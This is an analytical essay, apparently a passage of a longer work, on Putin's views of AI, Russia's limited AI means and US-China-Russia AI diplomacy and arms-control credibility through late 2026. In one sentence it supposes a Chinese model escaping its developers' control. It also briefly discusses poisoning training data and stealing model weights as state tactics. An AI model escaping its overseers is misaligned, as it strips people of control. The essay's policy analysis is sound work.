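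Putin probably recalled the old claim and then qualified it, which would reconcile the two accounts. Infox paraphrases the claim and directly quotes only "I spoke about this 10 years ago" (it was nine), which Putin could have said before either repeating the claim or changing his mind. *普京：俄需更新2036年前人工智能国家战略* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, draws on the Kremlin's own account and supports RBC's. It doesn't mention ruling the world. According to the report, Putin said that a country that wants to lead in AI must get people and autonomous systems to work together as fully as possible, and reorganize management and production around them.

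Putin now says that having the best AI model isn't enough, so the speech didn't simply repeat his claim that the leader in AI will rule the world. He still thinks that leading matters, and Izvestia reported that he warned about the risks of falling behind. His new view is convenient for him, since Russia doesn't have the best model, but it could still be true. It also resembles the bet some analysts think Xi has made on using AI widely.

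Putin spent much of the speech on sovereign AI. He didn't want Russia in a situation where people abroad "press a button, and everything stops working", as Kommersant quoted him. He thought it would be no less dangerous for foreigners to covertly use a program for their own ends. He said Russia's partners had "simply left" and put its companies in a difficult position, presumably meaning the Western firms that pulled out after the invasion of Ukraine. He also warned that a model trained on foreign values quietly suggests them to millions of people and shapes how they think.

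A Russian-owned model on Russian servers solves part of the problem, because a foreign company would need access to the system to switch it off. It also gives the Kremlin the influence that Putin fears foreigners would have. He wants Russia to control the safety, quality and behavior of its sovereign models, and he asked scientific and cultural institutions to digitize more material so that the models learn Russian values. Putin has jailed people for what they say about the army, so he will also care what chatbots say about it.

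Several of his proposals were practical:

- The government should update the national AI strategy to 2036 and approve a plan to carry it out.
- Every phone operating system used in Russia should have a screen where users choose an AI model or agent, with Russian ones among the options.
- Public-private partnerships should build data centers quickly and connect them to the grid.
- The law should define what AI agents may not do without human control.

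Sputnik's *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread* (2026) reported that Putin hopes to spread AI to every part of the economy and of people's lives. According to Vedomosti, he thinks AI can help Russia cope with its limited population. He has long worried about this, and the war has made it worse.

Putin said less about weapons. RT, a state broadcaster, quoted him as saying that AI could become an even more powerful tool for creating things or for doing harm, including in the military sphere. That remark could introduce an argument for military AI or for limiting it.

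### Forecast, ambition, warning or sales pitch

Taken literally, the 2017 sentence is a forecast. Putin kept returning to it over nine years, which suggests that he believed some version of it. But he hasn't acted as if he thought AI would decide who rules the world. In 2022 he started a war that cut Russia off from the main suppliers of advanced chips and led many of its programmers to emigrate. He may have expected a short war and mild sanctions, but he kept fighting after the war turned out to be long and the sanctions severe. Either he thought the forecast was unlikely to come true, or he thought it was too late for Russia to benefit, or he cared more about taking Ukraine.

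The same evidence counts against treating the sentence as a statement of ambition, because a leader determined to win would have protected the country's supply of chips. Putin would no doubt like Russia to lead, and Xinhua reported that he wants the strategy updated to help it gain a leading position, but leaders say this sort of thing about many industries.

Putin's words read much more like a warning against another country's monopoly. He objected to a monopoly in the 2017 lesson, said in 2019 that whoever secured one would rule the world, extended the objection to foreign products in 2023 and was worrying about the foreign button in 2026. The warning also fits his interests, since any monopoly in AI would belong to somebody else. That makes it more likely that he means it, but we can infer little from it about what he would do if Russia were ahead. Xi's line about a solo performance by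 one country is similarly weak evidence of what he would do if China were ahead.

He may also have been seeking investment at home, and the audiences for his speeches support this. In 2017 the state's technology employers were there to recruit. In 2026, according to the news agency Prime, the audience included the head of Sberbank, the ministers for the economy and digital development, the mayor of Moscow and the head of the oil company Gazprom Neft. These people control a good deal of Russia's spending. The choice screen would help Sberbank and Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, and Xinhua reported that one of Putin's stated aims was to help investment in Russian models pay off.

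Private investors will be reluctant to fund this, because they have watched the state seize other people's companies and would be putting their money into large buildings they can't move. State companies will likely pay for most of it.

Putin's warning about foreign control of AI supports his pitch for Russian AI, since fear of that control is a good reason to buy Russian. Together they explain most of what he has said about AI since 2019. His 2017 claim that the leader in AI will rule the world was probably a sincere guess about the future, made while he was trying to impress teenagers, and it is weak evidence that he plans to race for the lead.

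### What Russia has to work with

Putin revised the AI strategy in February 2024 and added targets for 2030. These targets are a useful guide to Russia's means, because governments rarely set targets below what they hope to achieve.

The computing target was to raise the combined power of Russia's supercomputers from 0.073 exaflops in 2022 to at least 1 exaflop, or a billion billion calculations per second. If the target refers to the high-precision arithmetic usually used to rank supercomputers, about 15,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running at peak speed would meet it. The American company xAI put 100,000 H100s in one data center in 2024. Company data centers may not all count toward the Russian total, so Russia could have a fair amount more computing power than that total, but it would need many times more to train a model that competed with the best.

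Russia can't make advanced AI chips. Its factories use manufacturing processes around two decades old, and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that made the more advanced processors Russian firms designed, stopped supplying them in 2022. Russian buyers get some foreign chips through third countries. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that an Indian pharmaceutical company had sent Russia 1,111 servers of a type that holds eight top AI chips, or nearly 9,000 chips in all, within about five months. Smuggling on that scale can keep a national chatbot running, but it is a slow and expensive way to build a frontier data center, and fear could lead sellers to stop at any time.

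The revised strategy aims for Russian organizations to spend at least 850 billion rubles a year on AI by 2030, up from 123 billion in 2022. At the late November exchange rate, the target is a little over $10 billion, about an eighth of the low estimate for Chinese AI investment in 2025 and a fortieth of what the four largest American spenders invested that year. Russia's 2026 budget gave national defense about 12.9 trillion rubles, 15 times the AI target for 2030, which suggests that the war is a higher priority for Putin than AI.

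Talent used to be Russia's great advantage, and its schools still train excellent mathematicians. The state wants the number of AI specialists graduating each year to rise from about 3,000 in 2022 to 15,500 in 2030. But the digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, estimated that around 100,000 IT workers left the country in 2022, although many of them still worked for Russian companies from abroad. Yandex's Dutch parent sold the Russian business to Russian buyers in 2024. The rest became Nebius, which has many of Yandex's former engineers and rents AI computing to Microsoft.

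The part of Yandex that stayed in Russia makes the YandexGPT models and the assistant Alice, and Sberbank makes GigaChat. Both companies have competent engineers and serve Russian speakers well. In November 2025 Sberbank published the weights of a GigaChat model with 702 billion parameters, which made it one of the larger open models of the time. Yandex acknowledged that it had started training YandexGPT 5 Pro from a model by Alibaba. That was a sensible way to save computing, but it makes it harder to judge how sovereign the model is. If an AI system absorbs the values of its makers, as Putin believes, YandexGPT 5 Pro may have absorbed some of Alibaba's.

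Russia has plenty of energy, and Kommersant reported that Putin ordered the development of large and small nuclear plants for AI. Electricity is a serious bottleneck for American companies that already have chips, but Russia doesn't have the chips, so more power stations won't help it very much.

### AI on the battlefield

Russia's position is better in drone warfare, where it has had constant practice. Its drones in Ukraine increasingly use AI to recognize targets and to keep flying when jamming cuts the link to the operator. In 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency described a Russian attack drone, the V2U, that could find and choose targets by itself. It ran on a small Chinese computer board with an Nvidia module that anyone could buy for robotics projects.

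A drone like that needs a few hundred dollars' worth of computing and a lot of real battlefield footage, which Russia has. Export controls work fairly well on data centers full of expensive chips but badly on pocket-sized parts. Russia can therefore make serious military use of AI while being far from the frontier. China has bigger factories and better models but much less combat experience.

The advantage has limits. Ukraine has the same experience and more Western help, and the two countries copy each other's ideas within months. A better AI model could also matter more in other kinds of fighting, such as finding flaws in an enemy's software or planning a large campaign. Skill with small drones wouldn't protect Russia against a country that was much better at these.

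### What a ruler who cannot win should want

If Putin does believe that AI could let one country impose terms on the others, what he would personally gain from dominance hardly affects his choice, because Russia has almost no chance of being that country. He has to consider who else might win and what he would have left if they did.

The threshold formula compares racing with settling for a single rival, so it needs changing here. In this example, Russia gets a share of 5 out of 100 if the United States dominates AI, 15 if China does, and 20 if neither does. As before, Putin values each share by its logarithm. For each policy, the table lists invented probabilities of these outcomes and the guaranteed share that Putin would value equally.

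| Policy | US dominates | China dominates | Neither does | Equally good certain share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build sovereign AI and wait | 60% | 20% | 20% | 8.2 |
| Help China | 50% | 30% | 20% | 9.2 |
| Disrupt the leaders, with no retaliation | 50% | 20% | 30% | 9.4 |
| Get binding limits on both leaders | 20% | 10% | 70% | 14.7 |

Given these numbers, limits are by far the best policy. Russia would also give up very little by accepting them, since it has no frontier models. A ruler who really believed that AI would make someone ruler of the world, and knew it wouldn't be him, should be one of the strongest supporters of an AI treaty.

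Putin can't impose limits on the leading AI countries, so he can get the outcome in the last row only if Washington and Beijing agree. He would get most of the benefit even if Russia didn't join, so he would be tempted to support limits for everyone else and ask for an exemption. Moving from waiting to limits is worth about 0.58 to him on the logarithmic scale. If losing power counts as a loss of 50, as in the earlier examples, an extra 1.2 percentage points of risk of elites overthrowing him for signing would cancel the whole gain.

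### Leaning on China

Helping China would serve Putin slightly better than waiting, and he has partly been doing so. At the end of 2024 he told the government and Sberbank to cooperate with China on AI. Russia also joined Xi's World AI Cooperation Organization as a founding member. Chinese open-weight models partly protect Russia from being cut off by a foreign supplier, since nobody can switch off a model that is already running on a Russian server. Russia would still need chips and newer models, though, and China's draft export controls could hold up the most advanced ones. Russia would then depend on Beijing instead of California for access.

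Putin's worries about covert use and foreign values apply equally to Chinese and American technology. Dependence could also reduce what Russia gets if China wins, because Beijing wouldn't need to offer much to a partner with no alternative. If dependence cut Russia's share in that case from 15 to 8, helping China would be worth 7.6 to Putin, less than waiting. It makes sense for him to take Chinese models and chips while they are available, and to maintain GigaChat in case China stops supplying them.

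### Disruption and niches

A country that can't build frontier AI may still be able to steal it, sabotage it or contaminate its training data. Russian agencies have long experience of hacking, and pro-Russian websites already publish enormous numbers of articles that seem to be written for the crawlers that collect AI training data. Stealing a model's weights would be the cheapest way for Russia to get close to the frontier, but it would need many chips to run them. Sabotage might slow down the leader in AI.

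The table leaves out retaliation. Suppose disruption could provoke a response that left Russia with a share of 1. If the chance of that were 10 percent, disruption would be worth only 7.5 to Putin, and waiting would be the better choice at any chance above about 6 percent. Open attacks on American data centers therefore look like a bad choice, while theft and deniable interference look more attractive because they seldom bring severe retaliation. Russia behaves roughly this way in other areas.

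Putin may gain more from threatening disruption than from causing it. In Jackson and Morelli's model, the country with the aggressive leader could collect a payment for keeping the peace. Putin has few other ways to join talks between the United States and China, and he might hope for sanctions relief or access to chips in return for restraint. If so, he has a reason to sound more dangerous about AI than he is.

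Russia can pursue military niches without anyone's permission and alongside any of the other policies. If better drones and cyber weapons added 2 to Russia's share in every outcome, waiting would be worth 10.5 instead of 8.2. Most of that gain comes from the case where the United States dominates, because an extra 2 means much more to a country with 5 than to one with 20. Military AI is similar to the small nuclear arsenals that appealed to personalist rulers, since its value lies in deterring others from coercing its owner.

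This analysis assumes that Putin holds his 2017 view. If he has come to believe what he said in November, that the newest models don't guarantee superiority, American leadership would frighten him less. If Russia's share under American dominance is raised from 5 to 12, limits gain him only 0.23 over waiting, compared with 0.58 before. He would then have less reason to sabotage anyone, but also less reason to sign an agreement on limits.

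## Talks on AI so far, and whether these rulers' promises would hold

Putin would do best if the United States and China, the two leading countries in AI, accepted binding limits on it, but only they can agree to those limits. By the end of November 2026 they had agreed to keep talking, to warn each other of serious AI incidents and, by the American account, to keep people involved in military decisions, but neither had agreed to build less AI.

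### From Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese objected to American restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement.

Joe Biden and Xi went further when they met in Lima, Peru, on November 16, 2024. They affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons and called for prudence in developing military AI. Two months earlier in Seoul, China had declined to endorse a document on military AI that made a similar point about nuclear weapons and had the support of about 60 countries. Xi was apparently more willing to make this commitment with an American president than in a larger group.

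The Lima statement covers only the final decision. An AI system could still collect and interpret the warnings that reach a president, and a president who launched missiles because of a machine's false alarm would technically have kept control. The statement defined no terms and provided for no inspections, and Biden had two months left in office when it was issued.

Donald Trump's government showed little interest in international rules for AI in 2025. In February, at an AI summit in Paris, the United States declined to sign a declaration that China signed. In September, a White House adviser told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralized control of AI by international bodies. By then, China was promoting its own international AI body, WAICO. When Trump met Xi in Busan, South Korea, on October 30, China's account of the meeting listed AI as a possible area of cooperation,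 but the practical results concerned tariffs, farm goods and rare-earth exports.

The talks became more regular in 2026. In September, Chinese and US negotiators discussed AI during trade consultations, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) called this the two countries' first AI dialogue, although Biden's officials had already held one in Geneva. Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails at the time.

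Xi then visited Washington. According to China's account of the visit, described by Stan (2026) in *‘Always under human control’*, he told Trump that the two countries could continue the dialogue and work together against the misuse of AI. The two governments agreed to hold another round by November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had said which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to disclose. The governments also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), which found no major breakthroughs.

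The White House announced that both sides would now call AI "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers. But ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese texts side by side, and the Chinese one uses "AI" throughout. The name hardly matters, but the discrepancy is a reason to be careful with one government's account of what the other has promised.

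An incident channel between the United States and China is worth having and requires very little of either country, but it helps only if somebody answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, Chinese defense minister Wei Fenghe declined a call from his American counterpart. A ruler who punishes people for bad news makes such a channel even less reliable, because an official who learned that a Chinese model had escaped its developers' control would have to tell Xi before anyone could tell Washington.

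Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, described a more ambitious agenda on November 10. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. That would be useful because each government would learn something about how seriously the other takes testing. There has been no clear public confirmation that the November round took place.

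### The Shenzhen summit

Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, during the annual summit of Asian and Pacific economies. The meeting lasted more than an hour and was the first three-way meeting of their countries' leaders, according to AP's *Trump, Xi, Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* (2026).

The full text of their declaration, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four points and does not mention AI. The leaders committed to reforming the United Nations, planned to increase supplies of refined fuel, and agreed that the International Criminal Court must not abuse its jurisdiction. They also reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but gave no date.

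Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, pointed out that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had agreed on the declaration's nuclear sentence 41 years earlier. He thought nearly every commitment protected the three men from accountability, repeated an old vow or expressed a wish for more fuel. The declaration's point about the court matters somewhat for AI because it calls the consent of states paramount. Rulers who take that view of a court would probably not let an international agency enforce limits on their data centers.

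Putin acknowledged at his press conference that the declaration set no ambitious goals and said nobody would be forced to comply with it, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). In the transcript published by Zavtra, a Russian nationalist newspaper, he said there was mutual understanding on some subjects, if not agreement, and that only God knows what will happen next.

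Putin said that he, Xi and Trump had discussed threats from AI at the Shenzhen summit, according to Parlamentskaya Gazeta, the Russian parliament's newspaper. RT reported that he also said AI has to develop without creating threats to security. A week later, at his AI conference in Moscow, he described the summit more positively, speaking of discussions about broad international cooperation in using AI, the news agency Prime reported.

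He also claimed that Russia has a global advantage in AI, RT reported. According to Moskva 24, a Moscow news outlet, he cited the country's electricity and its world-class reserves of oil, gas and coal. Russia lacks the chips to turn that energy into frontier AI, so the claim makes more sense as an offer to those who can build the best models. Russia might sell them power, or at least persuade them to include it in the talks.

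The most substantial promise so far comes from Bessent's account of a separate meeting between Trump and Xi. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports him saying the two leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. This goes beyond Lima because it also covers conventional weapons.

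The promise is still vague. Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how it would work. A commander who spends twenty seconds approving a list of targets is "involved", and nobody has said how large an operation must be to count as major. Most rulers would want a human in charge of a major attack anyway, if only because a human can be held responsible. The promise also doesn't include Russia, which uses more AI in combat than China does.

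### What each government refused

The Americans refused anything that might slow their companies. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation. According to Reuters, he also said he and Xi had agreed that guardrails were good. Both remarks could be sincere if by guardrails he means rules about military strikes rather than about training models.

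Washington also refused to relax its limits on chips. Bessent told CNBC that Nvidia's H200, which he called a second-tier chip, remained the best one China could buy. Three days before the summit, the Commerce Department had tightened the limits, including those on chips that Chinese companies rent in data centers abroad. The United States gave no public sign that it was considering offering China better chips as part of a larger bargain.

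China refused to discuss three-way cuts in nuclear weapons, as it always has. It has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each believed to have more than 5,000, so Beijing argues that the two larger powers should cut first. The same argument could complicate talks on AI. American companies have far more computing power than Chinese ones, so a freeze at present levels would look to Xi much like a nuclear freeze at 600 warheads against 5,000. He would probably want an equal ceiling or time for China to catch up, and the Americans would dislike both.

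Russia has so far refused rules on autonomous weapons, the kind of AI it has. In December 2024, Russia, Belarus and North Korea were the only countries to vote against a UN General Assembly resolution on these weapons, which 166 countries supported. Putin talks about the threats from AI, but his diplomats have opposed limits that would require Russia to give something up.

### Why a deal that suits both sides can still fail

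Even if these refusals softened and Washington and Beijing found terms that both preferred to a race, they could still fail to agree, because no court or police force can make a great power keep its word. A government keeps a promise only if it still wants to when the time comes. Fearon showed in a 1995 article that this commitment problem can cause a war even when both states know each other's strength perfectly and agree about the odds of winning.

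A shift in power is the most important case for AI. Suppose two countries will divide AI benefits worth 100 a year for five years. The weaker country could confront the stronger one now, perhaps by racing as fast as it can and sabotaging the stronger country's data centers, with a 30 percent chance of getting all 500. Each side would lose 10 in a confrontation, so confrontation is worth 140 to the weaker country (30 percent of 500, minus 10) and 340 to the stronger one. A deal that gave them 30 and 70 a year would be worth 150 and 350, so both would prefer it.

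If the stronger country's lead grows and the weaker one's chance drops to 10 percent after a year, confrontation would then be worth only 30 to the weaker country over the remaining four years (10 percent of 400, minus 10). The stronger country could cut the weaker one's share for those years to 30. Even if the weaker country got the entire 100 in the first year, it would end up with 130. Immediate confrontation is worth 140 to it, so it chooses that, although both countries would have been better off with the original deal.

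Fearon's own model has no final year. In it, the declining country fights if

δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − δ)².

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rising country's chances of winning now and later, δ is the value of next year's benefits relative to this year's, and *c* is the harm fighting does to the declining country, measured in years of the full benefits. If the rising country's chance goes from 0.7 to 0.9, δ is 0.9 and *c* is 1, the left side is 0.11 and the right side is 0.01, so the declining country fights.

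A smaller shift in power wouldn't necessarily prevent a deal. If the weaker country's chance in the five-year example fell only to 20 percent, it could count on 70 from the later years, and a payment of 70 in the first year would make up the difference. If the agreement kept its chance at 30 percent, it could count on 110 later, and an ordinary first-year share of 30 would be enough. So an AI deal has to divide the benefits fairly and also keep the balance of power from shifting faster than the stronger side can compensate the weaker one.

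Promises about AI would be difficult to enforce. If AI systems take over much of the work of improving AI, a lead of a few months could become very large before diplomats could respond. Much of the work is also easy to hide. Satellites can detect a data center, but a better training method can be stored on a laptop, and a government may not know what its own companies have discovered.

Fearon described another version of the problem, in which the thing being divided is itself a source of power. A country may refuse to give up a hill on its border, even for generous compensation, because its neighbor could use the hill to demand more later. Advanced chips are somewhat similar, because they are the obvious thing to offer Xi in return for accepting limits, but they would also strengthen China for the next negotiation.

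The United States is the stronger country, at least for now, so Xi has as much reason to doubt Trump's promises as Trump has to doubt Xi's.

### Whether it helps that one man decides

An American president needs the votes of two-thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty, and winning them can be expensive. To get New START, a nuclear treaty with Russia, approved, Barack Obama promised about $85 billion over ten years for the American nuclear weapons complex. The Senate approved it by 71 votes to 26. Xi and Putin don't have to make such concessions to their legislatures. If either decided that an AI deal served him, he could probably impose it on companies and officials who hated it, as Xi imposed the end of zero-Covid.

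Long-serving rulers also have more reason to protect their reputations. Putin has dealt with five American presidents, and if he broke a promise under one, the next would remember it. But Putin and Xi are both in their seventies, so this reason weakens every year.

The argument against relying on these rulers' promises is that a ruler who can impose a deal alone can also cancel it alone, without facing a hostile committee, a lawsuit or a lost election. Foreign governments know this, so they will trust his offers less. Autocracies do cooperate, as Mattes and Rodríguez found, but often in ways that already suit their rulers.

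A successor may also disown the deal, especially if he comes to power by attacking the man who made it. This risk is real but can be exaggerated. Mao agreed to a new relationship with the United States in 1972 and died four years later. Deng Xiaoping reversed much of what Mao had done, but he kept that policy and established full diplomatic relations in 1979. It seems to have mattered more to Deng that China still benefited from the opening than that Mao had begun it.

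American promises are not especially durable either. Trump left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, a treaty on medium-range missiles in 2019 (after years of American accusations that Russia was violating it) and a treaty on surveillance flights in 2020. A fair comparison weighs the risk that a ruler in China or Russia may change his mind against the risk that American voters may replace the president who made the promise.

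### Russia and New START

New START is a good test of both arguments because it lasted long enough to provide evidence for either. Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed it in 2010, while Putin was prime minister. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and allowed each up to 18 inspections a year on the other's territory. The two governments also exchanged data and thousands of notifications about where their weapons were.

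For about a decade Russia largely did what it had promised. When the treaty was about to expire in early 2021, Putin and Biden agreed to extend it for five years. Putin sent the extension to parliament on January 26, and both chambers approved it the next day.

Inspections under the treaty had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022, six months into the invasion of Ukraine, Russia refused to let them resume, complaining that sanctions made it hard for its own inspectors to travel. On February 21, 2023, Putin announced that he was suspending the treaty, and both chambers of parliament approved the suspension the next day. The same parliament had also taken one day to save the treaty, so its history illustrates both arguments well.

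Putin said that Russia would still respect the limits on numbers, and it seems to have come close to doing so. In January 2025 the US State Department judged that Russia had probably been near the warhead limit for much of 2024 and might have gone slightly over it at times, but without inspections the US could no longer be sure. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year after the treaty ended if the United States did the same. Trump said it sounded like a good idea, but no formal agreement followed, and the treaty expired in February 2026. According to AP, Trump wants a modernized replacement that includes China.

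The record is therefore less bad than the suspension suggests. Putin kept to the limit on Russia's arsenal, which was the easiest part of the promise to keep because Russia had little need or money for a larger arsenal while it was fighting in Ukraine. He dropped the part that let foreigners check. An AI agreement would depend more on such checks, because an unverified limit on computing would be worth much less than an unverified limit on missiles, which are large, slow to build and visible to satellites.

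He also gave up a working agreement because of an unrelated dispute. China similarly suspended arms-control talks with Washington in July 2024 over American weapons sales to Taiwan. An AI agreement would face the same danger, because there would be many other disputes that could disrupt it.

It's less clear that personalist rule caused any of this, since a collective leadership at war with an American-backed neighbor might also have sent the inspectors home. But Putin's personal power clearly made the reversal quick and free of resistance.

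### Xi's promise on commercial hacking

For China, the best comparison is a promise Xi made in Washington in September 2015. He and Obama agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the hacking of companies to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage, and the agreement included a hotline. Xi made the promise personally, it covered secret work on computers, and private security companies could count the break-ins.

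In June 2016 the American security company FireEye reported that break-ins by Chinese groups had fallen by about 90 percent in two years. But the decline had started in 2014, more than a year before the promise. The United States had charged five Chinese army officers with hacking in May 2014, and Xi was reorganizing the army and trying to stop officers from running businesses on the side. In the weeks before the summit, American officials had also signaled that they were preparing sanctions.

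The improvement did not last. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said China had gone well beyond the agreement, although there were still fewer attacks than before. The next month American prosecutors charged two men with a long hacking campaign against dozens of companies, working with China's Ministry of State Security. China denied the accusations. The ministry's hackers had become more active while the army's activity declined.

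Xi may have meant the promise and let it lapse once Trump's trade war removed his reason to keep it. Or he may have wanted all along to replace careless army hackers with more discreet ones, and promised the Americans something he was going to do anyway. Outsiders would have seen the same sharp improvement in 2016 either way, so they couldn't have used it to judge whether he was sincere.

Either way, the promise banned theft for commercial advantage but not for national security, and stealing an AI model's weights could easily count as both. A future AI agreement would probably have the same gap.

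Putin and Xi each kept his promise while it suited him, and neither faced a visible penalty at home when he stopped. Two cases can't establish how often personalist rulers break their word, and a researcher looking for kept promises could find some. But these cases suggest that an AI agreement should not depend on either man's continuing goodwill.

### What would make a promise believable

Inspection is the obvious remedy, but it has to be fast. Suppose a secret AI program has a 10 percent chance of being discovered each month. The chance of discovery is then 72 percent for a program that takes a year and 27 percent for one that takes three months. If success would gain the ruler 20 points and discovery would lose him 30, he cheats whenever the chance of discovery is below 40 percent. He would therefore start the three-month program but not the year-long one. As AI development speeds up,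 annual inspections become less useful.

Moscow accepted intrusive inspections for decades, starting with the Soviet treaty on medium-range missiles in 1987, but has refused them under New START since 2022. China has hosted hundreds of inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention but has never let anyone count its nuclear warheads. It usually argues that secrecy protects the weaker side. Xi could use the same argument to refuse inspections of data centers, particularly if inspectors might find them half empty.

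Limits on chips would be easier to check than limits on ideas. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of specialized chips, which come from a handful of factories and use a lot of electricity. Inspectors could count the chips and examine records of what a sample of them had been used for, and would not need to see the model itself. The limit would have to tighten over time, because better methods let developers achieve the same result with fewer chips.

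Beijing has resisted chip tracking that Americans would control. After members of the US Congress proposed requiring exported chips to report their location, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 to explain suspected security risks in a chip made for the Chinese market. Nobody has publicly tested whether Xi would accept a system that both countries ran and that also covered American chips.

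Washington may not have much time to use American sales records to estimate how much computing China has. Bessent said China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own chip industry, which he thought was many years behind. Once it catches up, those records will be of very little use. Russia poses the same problem on a smaller scale because it obtained many of its best chips through smuggling, and declaring them would help investigators find its suppliers.

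In a staged exchange, neither side has to trust the other with everything at once. Suppose each stage is worth 10 to a ruler, and he could gain an extra 15 in any stage by cheating, after which the exchange would end. If he expects at least two more stages, he would lose at least 20 to gain 15, so he doesn't cheat. The exchange shouldn't have a known last stage, because he would cheat in it. It also fails if a single stage could produce a decisive lead, since he would no longer need the later stages.

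Both governments have accepted exchanges like this. After Busan, the United States suspended some export restrictions for a year and China suspended some controls on rare earths, and each could have restored its own if the other cheated. In July 2022 Russia agreed to let Ukraine export grain through the Black Sea under a deal that the parties renewed every few months. Russia complained throughout that it wasn't getting its share of the benefits, and left after a year. The short renewals limited how much anyone lost when Putin withdrew, though they didn't make him reliable.

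One of the leaders still has to go first, and an early step that required a real sacrifice would be better evidence of his intentions than another summit. In December 1988 Gorbachev announced that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 troops without waiting for the West to match him. Western governments that had dismissed his earlier speeches found this harder to dismiss. Putin surely remembers it as the beginning of the Soviet collapse, which may be one reason he hasn't tried anything similar. He could make a modest start by resuming the exchange of nuclear data. Xi could let foreign experts test a leading Chinese model before its release, and Trump could license a limited number of better chips in return for checks on where they went.

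None of them had done so by the end of November. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. If they want to put the announced incident channel into practice, they could start by publishing a list of the incidents each side must report.
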